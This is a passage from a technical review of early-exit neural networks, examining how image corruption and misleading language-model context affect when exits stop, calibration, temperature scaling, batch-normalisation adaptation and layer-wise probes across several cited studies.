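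Suppose the same network processes 100 such photographs in each of three conditions, and reaching its exits takes 20%, 60% and 100% of the full computation.

| Photographs | Leave at exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Average computation | Right among those leaving at exits 1 and 2 | Underthought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 20 | 10 | 36% | 85 of 90 (94%) | 3 |
| Noisy | 40 | 30 | 30 | 56% | 49 of 70 (70%) | 15 |
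| Strongly blurred | 80 | 10 | 10 | 32% | 27 of 90 (30%) | 20 |

Noise makes the network exit later on average, and strong blur makes it exit slightly earlier. In both conditions, early answers become less accurate and underthinking increases, so average exit depth does not indicate how often the network stops too soon. On the strongly blurred photographs, only 20 of the 63 wrong answers at the first two exits count as underthinking. If every later exit would also misclassify the other 43 photographs, a higher threshold would only add computation for them.

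### Evidence on the direction of the shift

Mehra and colleagues' networks needed more computation on corrupted images than on clean ones to match the last layer's accuracy, a point on which their own results agree with Pacheco's.

*Federated Personalization of Early-Exit Networks* (2026) also reports later exits, in a test of an early-exit ResNet-18 on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for edge applications. With a threshold of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise slowed the network slightly because confidence at the early exits was often too low to stop. Its maximum speedup over the comparison networks fell from 2.05 times on clean images to 1.99 times on noisy ones.

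Khazem supports a similar claim with error rates for the first and last exits, but these would be the same wherever the images left.

The caption experiments in *Beyond Greedy Exits* gave the opposite result. As Bajpai and Hanawal added more Gaussian noise, all the early-exit methods ran faster relative to the full model. The table includes JEI-DNN, a method that learns during training when to exit, and methods from the previous section. The last column shows the fall in the CIDEr caption score between the weakest and strongest noise.

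| Method | Speed, noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 | Fall in caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× | 10% |
| JEI-DNN | 1.58× | 1.68× | 1.74× | 27% |
| BEEM | 1.60× | 1.71× | 1.82× | 21% |
| Risk control | 1.47× | 1.54× | 1.68× | 13% |
| UAT | 1.70× | 1.77× | 1.81× | 10% |

Bajpai and Hanawal measured speed per token (a word or part of a word), so shorter captions cannot explain the increase in speed. The model presumably stopped at shallower layers on noisier images. As noise increased, captions from JEI-DNN and BEEM got worse much faster than the full model's, as we would expect if they stopped too soon. UAT also sped up, but its score fell no faster than the full model's. Whether a model exits earlier or later therefore does not by itself determine whether its output suffers.

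How corruption changes exit depth depends on its strength, the network, the threshold and the number of classes. *Federated Personalization of Early-Exit Networks* uses a threshold of 0.8 for a ten-class dataset but 0.6 for datasets with 100 or 200 classes, because confidence rises more easily when there are fewer classes. Pacheco and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 was strict for 257 classes, so even a small loss of confidence could send an image to the cloud. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, wrong answers can pass the same threshold more easily.

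### What a study should report

The basic measurement is the share of images that leave at each exit, with the threshold fixed on clean data. A study should report it separately for each type and severity of corruption, because an average over fifteen types can hide that some make images leave earlier and others later. In the invented example, noisy and strongly blurred images together use an average of 44% of the full computation, compared with 36% for clean photographs, even though the blurred images leave earlier than the clean ones.

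Along with the share of images that left at each exit, the study should report the accuracy on only those images. For the whole network, it should also report oracle accuracy, underthinking and overthinking.

Corrupted test images are copies of clean ones, so researchers can also compare the two versions of each image. They could count how many corrupted images moved to a later exit, how many of those still stopped too early, and how many stopped earlier than their clean versions with a wrong answer. This would answer the question directly, using only records that an ordinary test already produces.

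The records should list both the last exit computed and the exit that gave the answer, because in Pacheco and colleagues' system an image could be sent to the cloud and back and still get its answer from an early exit.

### What late exits cost

A late exit costs the most when the remaining layers are on another machine. If $q$ is the share of images settled locally, the average time to an answer is roughly

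$$t_{\text{local}} + (1-q)\,t_{\text{cloud}}$$

where $t_{\text{local}}$ is the time spent on the local machine and $t_{\text{cloud}}$ the extra time for sending the features, running the remaining layers and returning the answer. Pacheco and colleagues measured the total time between a local machine in Rio de Janeiro and rented servers in three places.

| Cloud server | Data rate | Network round trip |
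|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 93 Mbit/s | 12 ms |
| Northern California | 68 Mbit/s | 182 ms |
| Paris | 42 Mbit/s | 213 ms |

The average time could be under 0.3 seconds with the server in São Paulo and over 3 seconds with the one in Paris. Three seconds is enough for about fourteen round trips to Paris, so distance alone explains little of the delay. Most of it presumably came from transferring the features. With the Paris server, every ten-point drop in the share of images classified locally adds at least 0.3 seconds to the average.

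Specialised exits reduced latency for all three servers, even counting the time taken by the extra network that identifies the corruption. The gains were largest at intermediate levels, such as a blur of 2 or 3 and noise of 10 or 20. At the strongest blur, the ordinary network could be faster because it classified more images locally, but it also made more mistakes.

The local machine's desktop graphics card was more powerful than the cloud server's, so using the cloud saved little computing time to offset the transfer time. On a weaker device, the remaining layers would take longer to run locally, and sending images to the cloud would compare more favorably.

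When there is a deadline, a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2024) examine this problem in *Early exit deep neural networks for distorted images on edge environments* and also consider combining the answers of several exits.

Late exits add less time and energy when the whole network runs on one device. *Adaptive AI* reports how much time and energy its MobileNetV2 uses on the low-power GAP9 chip if the network always stops at a given exit.

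| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 22.2 ms | 26.8 ms | 37.5 ms | 49.3 ms |
| Energy per image | 0.9 mJ | 1.2 mJ | 1.6 mJ | 2.1 mJ |
| Accuracy on clean images | 34.6% | 54.8% | 77.8% | 80.3% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the network averaged 35.0 ms and 1.6 mJ per clean image. If corruption lowered its confidence enough that every image ran to exit 4, the time would rise by about 41% and the energy by 31%, which would cancel the savings from early exits.

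The effect on battery life would be smaller, because the camera and radio use the same energy whichever exit an image takes. *Adaptive AI* considers a camera with a 1,000 mJ battery that classifies one image every half hour for twelve hours a day. The battery lasts 11.4 days with early exits and would last about 10 days if every image ran to exit 4. Sending a two-byte result by radio takes 2 mJ, about as much as running the whole network. Sending thousands of feature values to a server would therefore probably use far more energy than running the remaining layers on such a device.

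Late exits can also become more common even when the images aren't corrupted. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) changed the frequency of the classes that usually exit early. In one test, a cascade that did not adapt to the change cut latency by a factor of only 1.45 and energy by 1.53, compared with always running the full model.

Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better answer. *UniExit* (2026) describes a system that uses deeper exits when the time limit allows. To keep these exits from replacing right answers with wrong ones, its training increases the loss weight by a fixed amount from each exit to the next. A system that uses all its available time is more likely to make this error, known as overthinking, on corrupted images.

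## Is the fault in the confidence scores or in the features?

Mehra and colleagues attribute both underthinking and overthinking to lost calibration. If they are right, repairing the confidence scores without changing the rest of the network should reduce both errors. But if the fault is in the features that the layers pass to each exit, better confidence scores can fix only part of the problem.

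### What temperature scaling cannot change

Temperature scaling does not change any exit's predicted class, so it cannot change the inconsistency between exits, the oracle exit for each image, the oracle's accuracy or the set of futile inputs. The patience rule also uses only predicted classes, so scaling cannot change how often it underthinks or overthinks.

Temperature scaling can change which exit gives the answer under the confidence rule. In a hypothetical case, a network classifies a noisy photograph of a cat with a confidence threshold of 0.8 and a separate temperature for each exit.

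| Version | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | Dog, 0.84 | Cat, 0.78 | Dog, 0.90 | Dog, from exit 1 (underthought) |
| Exit 1 less confident | Dog, 0.70 | Cat, 0.78 | Dog, 0.90 | Dog, from exit 3 (overthought) |
| Exit 1 less confident, exit 2 more | Dog, 0.70 | Cat, 0.83 | Dog, 0.90 | Cat, from exit 2 |

If only exit 1's overconfidence is corrected, the network goes from underthinking to overthinking. It classifies the photograph correctly if exit 2 also becomes more confident. Exit 2 is right and exit 3 is wrong in all three versions, so the inconsistency is the same.

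Inconsistency must therefore come from the features and the exits' classifiers. It may rise with calibration error because, as Nam and colleagues suggest, networks mistake unfamiliar images for patterns they learned in training, which would make an exit both wrong and confident.

Temperature scaling also does much the same as moving the threshold. With two classes and a difference $s$ between their logits, the scaled confidence passes the threshold $\tau$ when

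$$s > T \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With a temperature $T$ of 2 and a threshold of 0.8, an image exits only if $s$ exceeds 2.77, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.94 without scaling. With more classes the match is only approximate, because scaling can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. Still, setting a temperature for each exit has roughly the same effect as setting a threshold for each exit. Separate temperatures would narrow the gap to the oracle only if they gave a better trade-off between underthinking and overthinking than a common threshold does.

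Some other calibration methods can change the predicted class. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a separate factor, and matrix scaling mixes the logits of different classes, which in effect adds a new classifier to the exit. Kubaty and colleagues tested both on clean Tiny ImageNet images. At 25% of the full computation, vector scaling gave 48.9% accuracy, the same as temperature scaling, while matrix scaling gave only 37.1% and left a calibration error of 19%. Matrix scaling has about 40,000 parameters for 200 classes, so it probably overfitted.

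### New batch-normalisation statistics

The batch-normalisation test by Mehra and colleagues changes the features directly. Batch normalisation rescales each feature $h$ inside the network:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, a network normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ of its clean training images. Corruption changes the true mean and variance, so the rescaled features no longer have the range that later layers were trained on. The adaptation recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on the corrupted images. It needs no labels and does not change the learned weights.

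Accuracy on corrupted images rose by about ten points. Calibration error fell slightly, especially on CIFAR-10, but underthinking rose a little, overthinking did not change, and inconsistency hardly fell.

Calibration improved slightly in the test, but underthinking increased slightly, whereas the calibration view predicts a decrease. Both changes were too small to be strong evidence against that view. The test also shows that features can become much better for classification without making the exits more consistent.

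The shares of underthinking and overthinking need care here, because Mehra and colleagues calculate them relative to the solvable images, and adaptation changes which images are solvable. If $a_O$ is the oracle's accuracy and $u$ and $v$ are the two shares, the network's accuracy is

$$a_O\,(1-u-v)$$

For the 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, the oracle's accuracy was 80.1% and the practical rules reached roughly 68%, so $u+v$ was about 15%. If that share stayed the same while the rules' accuracy rose to 78%, the oracle's accuracy must have risen to about 92%. Almost all of the improvement would have come from images that no exit had classified correctly before. Avoidable mistakes would have grown from about 12 to 14 per 100 images, because more images would have had at least one exit that classified them correctly.

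This could also explain the small rise in underthinking. Suppose 80 of 100 images are solvable and the network underthinks 8 of them, or 10%. Adaptation makes 12 more images solvable, and the network underthinks 3 of those. The share rises to 11 of 92, or 12%, although the results for the first 80 haven't changed. Measuring underthinking only on images that are solvable both before and after adaptation would remove this effect.

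Newer work also finds a gain in accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, applied the same kind of adaptation to a 28-layer Wide ResNet without early exits and tested it on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on average (95% interval 9.4 to 15.1), but the gain varied widely.

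| Corruption family | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 points |
| Blur | 14.4 points |
| Digital | 7.3 points |
| Weather | 4.6 points |

Under the most severe impulse noise, the hardest condition, adaptation raised accuracy from 27.1% to 63.7%. It made the network slightly worse in seven of the 75 conditions, all mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the original network was already at least 90% accurate.

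Guha Majumdar and Saha measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence about stopping. But the results suggest that Mehra and colleagues' averages could hide opposite effects. Adaptation might reduce underthinking under noise, where it changes the features most, and increase it in fog.

Adaptation may also work less well when images actually leave early. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that accuracy over six corruption types rose from 82.3% with batches of 32 images to 83.6% with batches of 512, since larger batches give better estimates of the mean and variance. If 150 of 200 images leave at the first exit, the statistics for the later layers come from only the other 50, which are also harder than average.

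AugMix, by contrast, improved accuracy, calibration and stopping together. The table compares both changes with a third, which nobody appears to have tested on an early-exit network.

| Change to the network | Accuracy of the exits | Calibration error | Inconsistency | Underthinking | Overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix training | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| New batch-normalisation statistics | Higher | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged | Slightly higher | Unchanged |
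| Temperatures fitted on corrupted images | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged | Unknown | Unknown |

Overthinking fell when inconsistency fell and otherwise did not change, as we would expect if the fault is in the features and classifiers. But calibration also improved much more with AugMix, so the comparison does not rule out poor calibration as the cause.

### Why later layers can be worse

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) provide more direct evidence about the features. They froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to the features at each layer, which resembles adding exits to a finished backbone. They trained the probes only on the original training images in the "zero-shot" setting, and on labelled images from the shifted data in the "few-shot" setting.

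The experiments covered image corruptions, changes in artistic style, digits whose colour stopped predicting the label, and groups that were rare in training. The last layer was usually the best on clean data, but an intermediate layer often beat it under shift. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the best intermediate layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate in the zero-shot setting, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100-C, the advantage was 3 points for an 18-layer ResNet and 1 point for a vision transformer. The largest gap was on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where using an intermediate layer instead of the last raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 56% to 82%.

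The few-shot results for the ResNet on CIFAR-10-C show where the loss occurs. Earlier layers have more features, which might give their probes an advantage, so Uselis and Oh also compressed every layer to 512 features.

| Layer | Original number of features | Accuracy | Accuracy with 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
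| 8 (last before the classifier) | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

These probes were trained on labelled images with the same corruption as the test images, but the one at layer 8 still did 5.4 points worse than the one at layer 6. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 512 units improved the result at layer 8 by less than a point. The last layers seem to discard information that would have helped with corrupted images, or at least make it much harder to use, and changing the confidence scores cannot recover it.

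The difference in accuracy also sets a minimum for inconsistency. If one classifier is right on 75.3% of images and a later one on 69.9%, the earlier one must be right and the later one wrong on at least 5.4% of all images. The true figure is higher if the later classifier corrects some of the earlier one's mistakes.

Uselis and Oh suggest that later layers are more sensitive to the shift. They measured this by comparing distances between features:

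$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|1 - \frac{d(\text{training},\ \text{test})}{d(\text{training},\ \text{training})}\right|$$

where $d$ is the average squared distance between pairs of images from the two sets. A value of zero means that test images are as far from the training images as those are from one another. On both corrupted CIFAR datasets, intermediate layers were less sensitive than the last one.

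This means a middle exit can be the best place for an early-exit network to stop on a corrupted image, even if the exit's confidence is low. Continuing until some exit is confident may use more computation and give a worse answer.

However, Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled images from the shifted data. An engineer without such labels would not know which exit to prefer, and the best layer for a given corruption often differed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. In the few-shot setting, the vision transformer gained only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100-C. Joint training of early exits also changes the layers, so probes on a frozen network are only a rough guide to how jointly trained exits would perform.

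Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found a similar pattern in a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet. They trained probes on 11 datasets, including five corruption types from CIFAR-10-C. The further a dataset was from the pretraining images, the more accuracy declined in the last layers. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the dataset, the last layers again gave the highest accuracy. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same reversal, even for images with speckle noise, where the fine-tuned network reached 89.6% accuracy. Training on corrupted images can therefore repair the features if labelled examples are available.

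An exit's position within a transformer block also matters. Each block's feedforward part temporarily quadruples the number of features. Odonnat and colleagues found that probes on these expanded features were about 3.5 points more accurate under speckle noise than probes on the block's output, but almost 7 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10.

Sabour and colleagues keep the backbone frozen and add small modules, which they train to move the features of corrupted images towards those of cleaner images at every depth. In an early-exit network, this could improve both the predictions and the confidence of each exit, so, like AugMix, it would be a possible remedy but a poor test of which fault matters more.

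### Which exits are the most overconfident?

Mehra and colleagues say that confidence is least trustworthy at the early exits. Ghanathe and Wilton's results suggest the opposite. Of the separate networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the largest was by far the worst calibrated on corrupted images. The smallest network was right on only 20% of these images and the largest on only 25%. If all of their calibration error was overconfidence, their average confidence was about 48% and 68%, respectively.

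The pattern also depends on the corruption. The table shows how far average confidence fell, relative to clean images, in networks with one to four stacks of layers. The negative number means confidence rose.

| Corruption | One stack | Two stacks | Three stacks | Four stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 7% | −1% | 12% | 13% |

The smaller networks lost more confidence in fog, while the larger ones lost more under noise. To explain this, Ghanathe and Wilton argue that shallow classifiers respond better to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, as with fog, and deep ones respond better to uncertainty from randomness in the image itself, as with noise.

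If the exits of a single network behaved the same way, noise and fog would cause different errors. Under noise, the early exits would keep most of their confidence and stop the network on wrong answers, as Mehra and colleagues describe. In fog, the early exits would pass more images to later exits that stay confident whether or not they are right. Both accounts could then be correct, each for a different corruption. Measuring each exit's calibration error under each corruption would show whether they are.

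### QUTE and falling accuracy on small devices

Ghanathe and Wilton used these findings to design QUTE, a network for microcontrollers with only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. It uses early exits during training but not to stop inference early. The network ends in several small output blocks, each paired with an early exit at a different depth. Before every training batch, the method copies the weights of one layer in each early exit into the matching layer of its output block. This is meant to teach each block to predict like a shallower classifier.

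After training, engineers remove the early exits and the original output block, which Ghanathe and Wilton found overconfident. The network then averages the class probabilities $p_k$ from its $K$ remaining blocks:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x)$$

This gives some of the benefit of an ensemble in one pass. On a microcontroller with 256 KB of storage, the CIFAR-10 version took 298 milliseconds per image, compared with 291 for the ordinary network. An ensemble of separate networks and an ensemble of ordinary early exits were both too large for the device.

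Without labels, a device in the field can't measure its own accuracy. Ghanathe and Wilton instead average the confidence of the last 100 predictions and raise an alarm when the average falls below a chosen limit. In their tests, an alarm counted as correct if accuracy over those 100 predictions was at least three standard deviations below its average on clean data. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when a method catches most real drops with few false alarms.

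| Test data | Ordinary network with temperature scaling | QUTE design with temperature scaling, no weight copying | QUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted handwritten digits | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Corrupted speech commands | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 3 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

On digits and speech, copying the weights helped much more than rescaling the confidence. On digits corrupted with fog, the temperature-scaled design without copying had a median confidence of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for QUTE, which copies the weights. This supports the view that how a network forms its predictions matters more than how it scales them. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the two designs performed almost equally well, and most of the advantage over the ordinary network came from having several output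 blocks.

An early-exit network could use a similar alarm to detect when its exit thresholds no longer suit the images it receives. Because the alarm covers a run of 100 images, it would not show which ones had exited too early. It would also miss corruptions that lower accuracy but leave confidence high.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to recalibrate each exit on labelled corrupted images and then measure underthinking again, but no existing test does this. Kubaty and colleagues used temperatures fitted on ordinary photographs when they tested under shift, and the specialised exits for blurred and noisy images had new classifiers as well as new temperatures.

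Researchers could run the experiment on networks like those of Mehra and colleagues without retraining them. They would split the 10,000 photographs behind CIFAR-10-C in half, fit temperatures on the corrupted copies of one half, and test on those of the other. Splitting by photograph matters because the same picture appears under every corruption. With seven exits and 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, they would fit 525 temperatures, one for each exit under each combination. Temperature scaling doesn't change the class each exit predicts, so any change in underthinking must come from the confidence scores.

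A fall in underthinking would not by itself confirm the calibration view, because if the new temperatures lower confidence, the network will run more layers, just as it would with a higher threshold. The fair comparison is with the original network at a threshold that uses the same average computation. Both versions should also answer from the last exit when no exit passes the threshold. Otherwise, temperature scaling could change the answer by changing which exit is most confident.

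The sum of underthinking and overthinking at equal computation determines the gap to the oracle, which corruption widened by about 5 points on average. If recalibration removed most of that increase, lost calibration would be the main cause. If recalibration instead reduced underthinking and raised overthinking by the same amount, it would only have made the same trade-off as changing the exit threshold. The second result seems more likely under any single corruption, because changing the temperature has much the same effect as changing the threshold, although setting a separate temperature for each exit might bring some improvement.

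Two more versions of the experiment would help locate the fault. In one, a small network at each exit would learn from labelled corrupted images to predict whether the exit's answer is right. It would use all the class probabilities, so it could separate some right and wrong answers that have the same confidence. In the other, researchers would retrain the exits' classifiers on corrupted images and freeze the layers below them, as Uselis and Oh did with their probes. If deeper retrained exits still misclassified images that shallower ones got right, the fault would lie mainly in the features.

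## Does the problem persist in newer vision models and in language models?

Mehra and colleagues tested two small convolutional networks on tiny images. In some newer vision models, confidence stays much closer to accuracy on corrupted images, but the main studies measured this only at the last layer. Language models with early exits still make confident mistakes at intermediate layers. When they generate text, each mistake also becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

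### Recent image classifiers

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a 50-layer ResNet, a vision transformer and the Swin Transformer). It tests all six on ImageNet and on 95 corrupted versions of it, one for each of 19 corruption types at five severities.

On clean images, the recent models were more accurate than the older ones but worse calibrated, with confidence that was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 9.4%, while the older vision transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. As corruption became more severe, calibration error fell for the recent models but rose for the older ones, as it had in the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues.

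In all six models, corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy. This worsened calibration in the older models, which were already overconfident, but improved it in the recent ones, which were underconfident. The change was also smaller in the recent models, so their improvement over the older ones is not only due to two errors cancelling. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption.

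Results on uncorrupted photographs from other sources were similar. On ImageNet-V2, a later test set that follows the original collection procedure, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, calibration got much worse in the older models and stayed about the same in the recent ones. ImageNet-A is unfair to the ResNet, however, because its creators chose photographs that a 50-layer ResNet misclassifies.

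ECE can fall under distribution shift even as the answers that pass a fixed exit threshold become less accurate. Suppose a model's answers at 0.8 confidence are right 90% of the time on clean images and 82% of the time on corrupted ones. Calibration at that confidence improves, because the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the error rate rises from 10% to 18%. The answers are still right more often than their confidence indicates, so underconfidence acts as a safety margin, but it would also make an early-exit network run extra layers on clean images.

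### Calibrating an underconfident model

Temperature scaling can remove this margin. Fitted on clean images, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, presumably by raising the model's confidence. The same correction can make a model overconfident once its accuracy falls. EVA's ECE was 1.8 points higher with scaling than without it at severity 4, and 3.4 points higher at severity 5. Scaling also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A.

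Recalibration still helped the ResNet and the older vision transformer under shift, but it helped less as the shift became more severe. Even so, the recent models had lower ECE after recalibration.

Calibration on clean data can still work under heavy corruption. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes a correction fitted only on clean images and tests it at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. The ImageNet models were a 152-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. On every dataset and model, the correction had the lowest ECE on corrupted images among the methods compared, or was statistically tied for the lowest. Results were less consistent for negative log-likelihood, which also depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

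### Fine-tuned foundation models

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion about recalibration in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight image-classification tasks and tested them on shifts such as a different hospital scanner, a different tissue stain or photographs from other places. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, including CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images.

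Roschewitz and colleagues found that the fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift, whichever calibration method was used. After a further test, they attributed this advantage to pretraining rather than model size. Post-hoc calibration still helped these models, especially when the calibration set included some unrelated images. Adding texture images, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, worked well even for medical tasks. Temperature scaling with these extra images gave the best calibration, averaged across ordinary and shifted data, on six of the eight datasets.

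The two studies disagree less about recalibration than they seem to. Hekler and colleagues fitted their corrections only on familiar images, so the fitted temperature did not account for unfamiliar ones. Fitting the temperature on texture pictures lowers the model's confidence, because the model has no right answer to give on them.

Training can have a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which replaces each all-or-nothing training label with a slightly less certain one, with a penalty on overconfident predictions. For models trained from scratch and not recalibrated afterwards, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on two of them it halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. It often made calibration on familiar data worse. In both studies, lower confidence on familiar images may help keep a model calibrated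 on unfamiliar ones.

The studies also differ on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on pictures of skin lesions and added 15 kinds of corruption. Calibration error again rose with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs rather than from the networks' design. The amount of pretraining data cannot fully explain the robustness, because their older vision transformer was also pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet.

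Roschewitz and colleagues found that, on medical tasks, foundation models kept their advantage over models trained from scratch. Hekler's medical models all started from pretrained weights. Both findings can therefore be true, because pretraining may make a medical classifier better calibrated than training from scratch would, even if its calibration still gets worse under corruption.

### Confidence at the highest severity

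A stopping rule depends less on whether 0.9 confidence means 90% accuracy than on whether higher confidence still means higher accuracy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*. They used a 50-layer ResNet, a vision transformer and CLIP on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at severity 5, the highest level of corruption, then grouped the predictions into confidence bins 0.05 wide and measured the accuracy in each bin.

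Accuracy rose steadily with confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, answers with confidence above 0.95 were almost always right. If this held at every exit, a high enough threshold could still keep early answers accurate under severe corruption, although few images might reach it.

However, Chen and colleagues pooled all fifteen corruption types, which differ greatly in difficulty. In another of their tests at the same severity, a 26-layer ResNet was right on 90% of CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness but only 27% with Gaussian noise. For example, 9,000 answers with confidence above 0.95 might come from brightness changes and be 99% right, while 500 come from noise and are 60% right. The pooled accuracy would be 97%, but the model would be wrong on 40% of its most confident answers for images from a noisy camera. Separate curves for each corruption would show whether this happens.

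Chen and colleagues also compared confidence with entropy, the stopping signal in BranchyNet. On images where the classifier and CLIP disagreed, confidence indicated each model's loss better than entropy did. The typical range of entropy also differed between models, which made its values hard to compare. The exits of a single network are also different classifiers, so one entropy threshold might work poorly for some of them.

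### Exits inside vision transformers

None of these results shows how an intermediate exit would behave. An exit added to a pretrained model has a new classifier and uses features that have passed through fewer layers, so its calibration may differ from the last layer's. No one appears to have published calibration errors for each exit of a vision transformer on corrupted images.

Mofakhami and colleagues tested early exits in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, but only on clean images. In a large MSDNet with eight exits, ECE on CIFAR-100 increased with depth, which fits Ghanathe and Wilton's finding that deeper networks were worse calibrated. They also put a classifier on every layer of a vision transformer. On a plain photograph of a snake, several early layers were confident in wrong answers, and a threshold of 0.75 made the network exit at layer 5 with a wrong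 answer. This is only one image, but it shows that a transformer can exit too early even when the image is easy.

Features can also change because of errors inside the network. *Amortized-Precision Quantization for Early-Exit Vision Transformers* (2026) studies quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. Lowering the precision of one block at a time made the exits less reliable, especially when confidence was close to the threshold. In those cases, the risk ratio was 2.70 for stopping too soon and 1.65 for continuing too long.

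On ImageNet, the paper also compares four ways of distributing an average of four bits per weight. With the least accurate, which gave every block the same precision, the transformer ran 9.1 layers on average and classified 73.6% of images correctly. With the most accurate, the paper's own method, it ran 7.3 layers and classified 79.4% correctly. Distorted features can therefore make a transformer slower and less accurate, as corruption did in the small convolutional networks. But noise in an image changes the features differently, so the effect may differ in size.

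The best evidence on corrupted inputs is still the noisy-image captioning experiment in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, but it measures caption quality rather than the calibration of each exit.

Later layers can also override what the image shows, so running every layer is not always safer. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tests exits in three LLaVA models, which answer questions about images. When the exits answered the 90% of questions on which they were most confident, an exit at layer 18 was as accurate as the full model, but one at layer 16 was not. On questions where the image conflicted with the model's prior expectation, an exit at layer 20 followed the image more often than the full model did, by 6.8, 1.6 and 7.0 percentage points in the three models, although overall accuracy was about the same.

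### Language models with misleading context

For a language model, the equivalent of a corrupted image may be a misleading document or a set of wrongly labelled examples. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues study such inputs in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They tested four Llama models on eight classification tasks, with correct or incorrect examples in the prompt, and T5-Large on questions paired with helpful or misleading passages.

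Deeper layers follow wrong examples more closely, so the last layer is a poor standard of safety here. Wynn and colleagues instead compare the early-exit answer with the answer that the full model gives without any context. The risk at threshold $\tau$ is

$$R_c(\tau) = E\bigl[\ell(\bar{y}_\tau(x,c), y) - \ell(\hat{y}(x), y)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the context and $y$ the right answer. The early-exit answer is $\bar{y}_\tau(x,c)$, the full model's answer without context is $\hat{y}(x)$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is positive if using the context causes more errors than it prevents. If no exit passes the threshold, the system discards the context and returns $\hat{y}(x)$.

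They then use risk control to choose a threshold that keeps this risk below a limit $\epsilon$. Their procedure needs losses between 0 and 1, but here the loss is −1 whenever the context corrects a mistake. Earlier work replaced negative losses with zero. If context corrects 20 answers in 100 and spoils 10, the true risk is −0.10, but that replacement turns it into 0.10, which would rule out the threshold under a 5% limit. Wynn and colleagues keep the benefit by rescaling both the loss and the limit:

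$$\ell' = \frac{\ell_c+1}{2}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon+1}{2}$$

where $\ell_c$ is the difference between the two losses. A limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525, and a loss of −1 becomes 0.

### Why the first half of the layers has no exits

This method failed at first when the Llama models could exit at any layer. Early layers were often confident in wrong answers, and the text they produced was very poor. A threshold low enough to allow useful exits also accepted these wrong answers. Wynn and colleagues therefore allowed exits only in the second half of the network, from layer 16 of 32, where the models were more accurate and less overconfident. They chose this starting layer by experiment and note that other tasks may need a different one.

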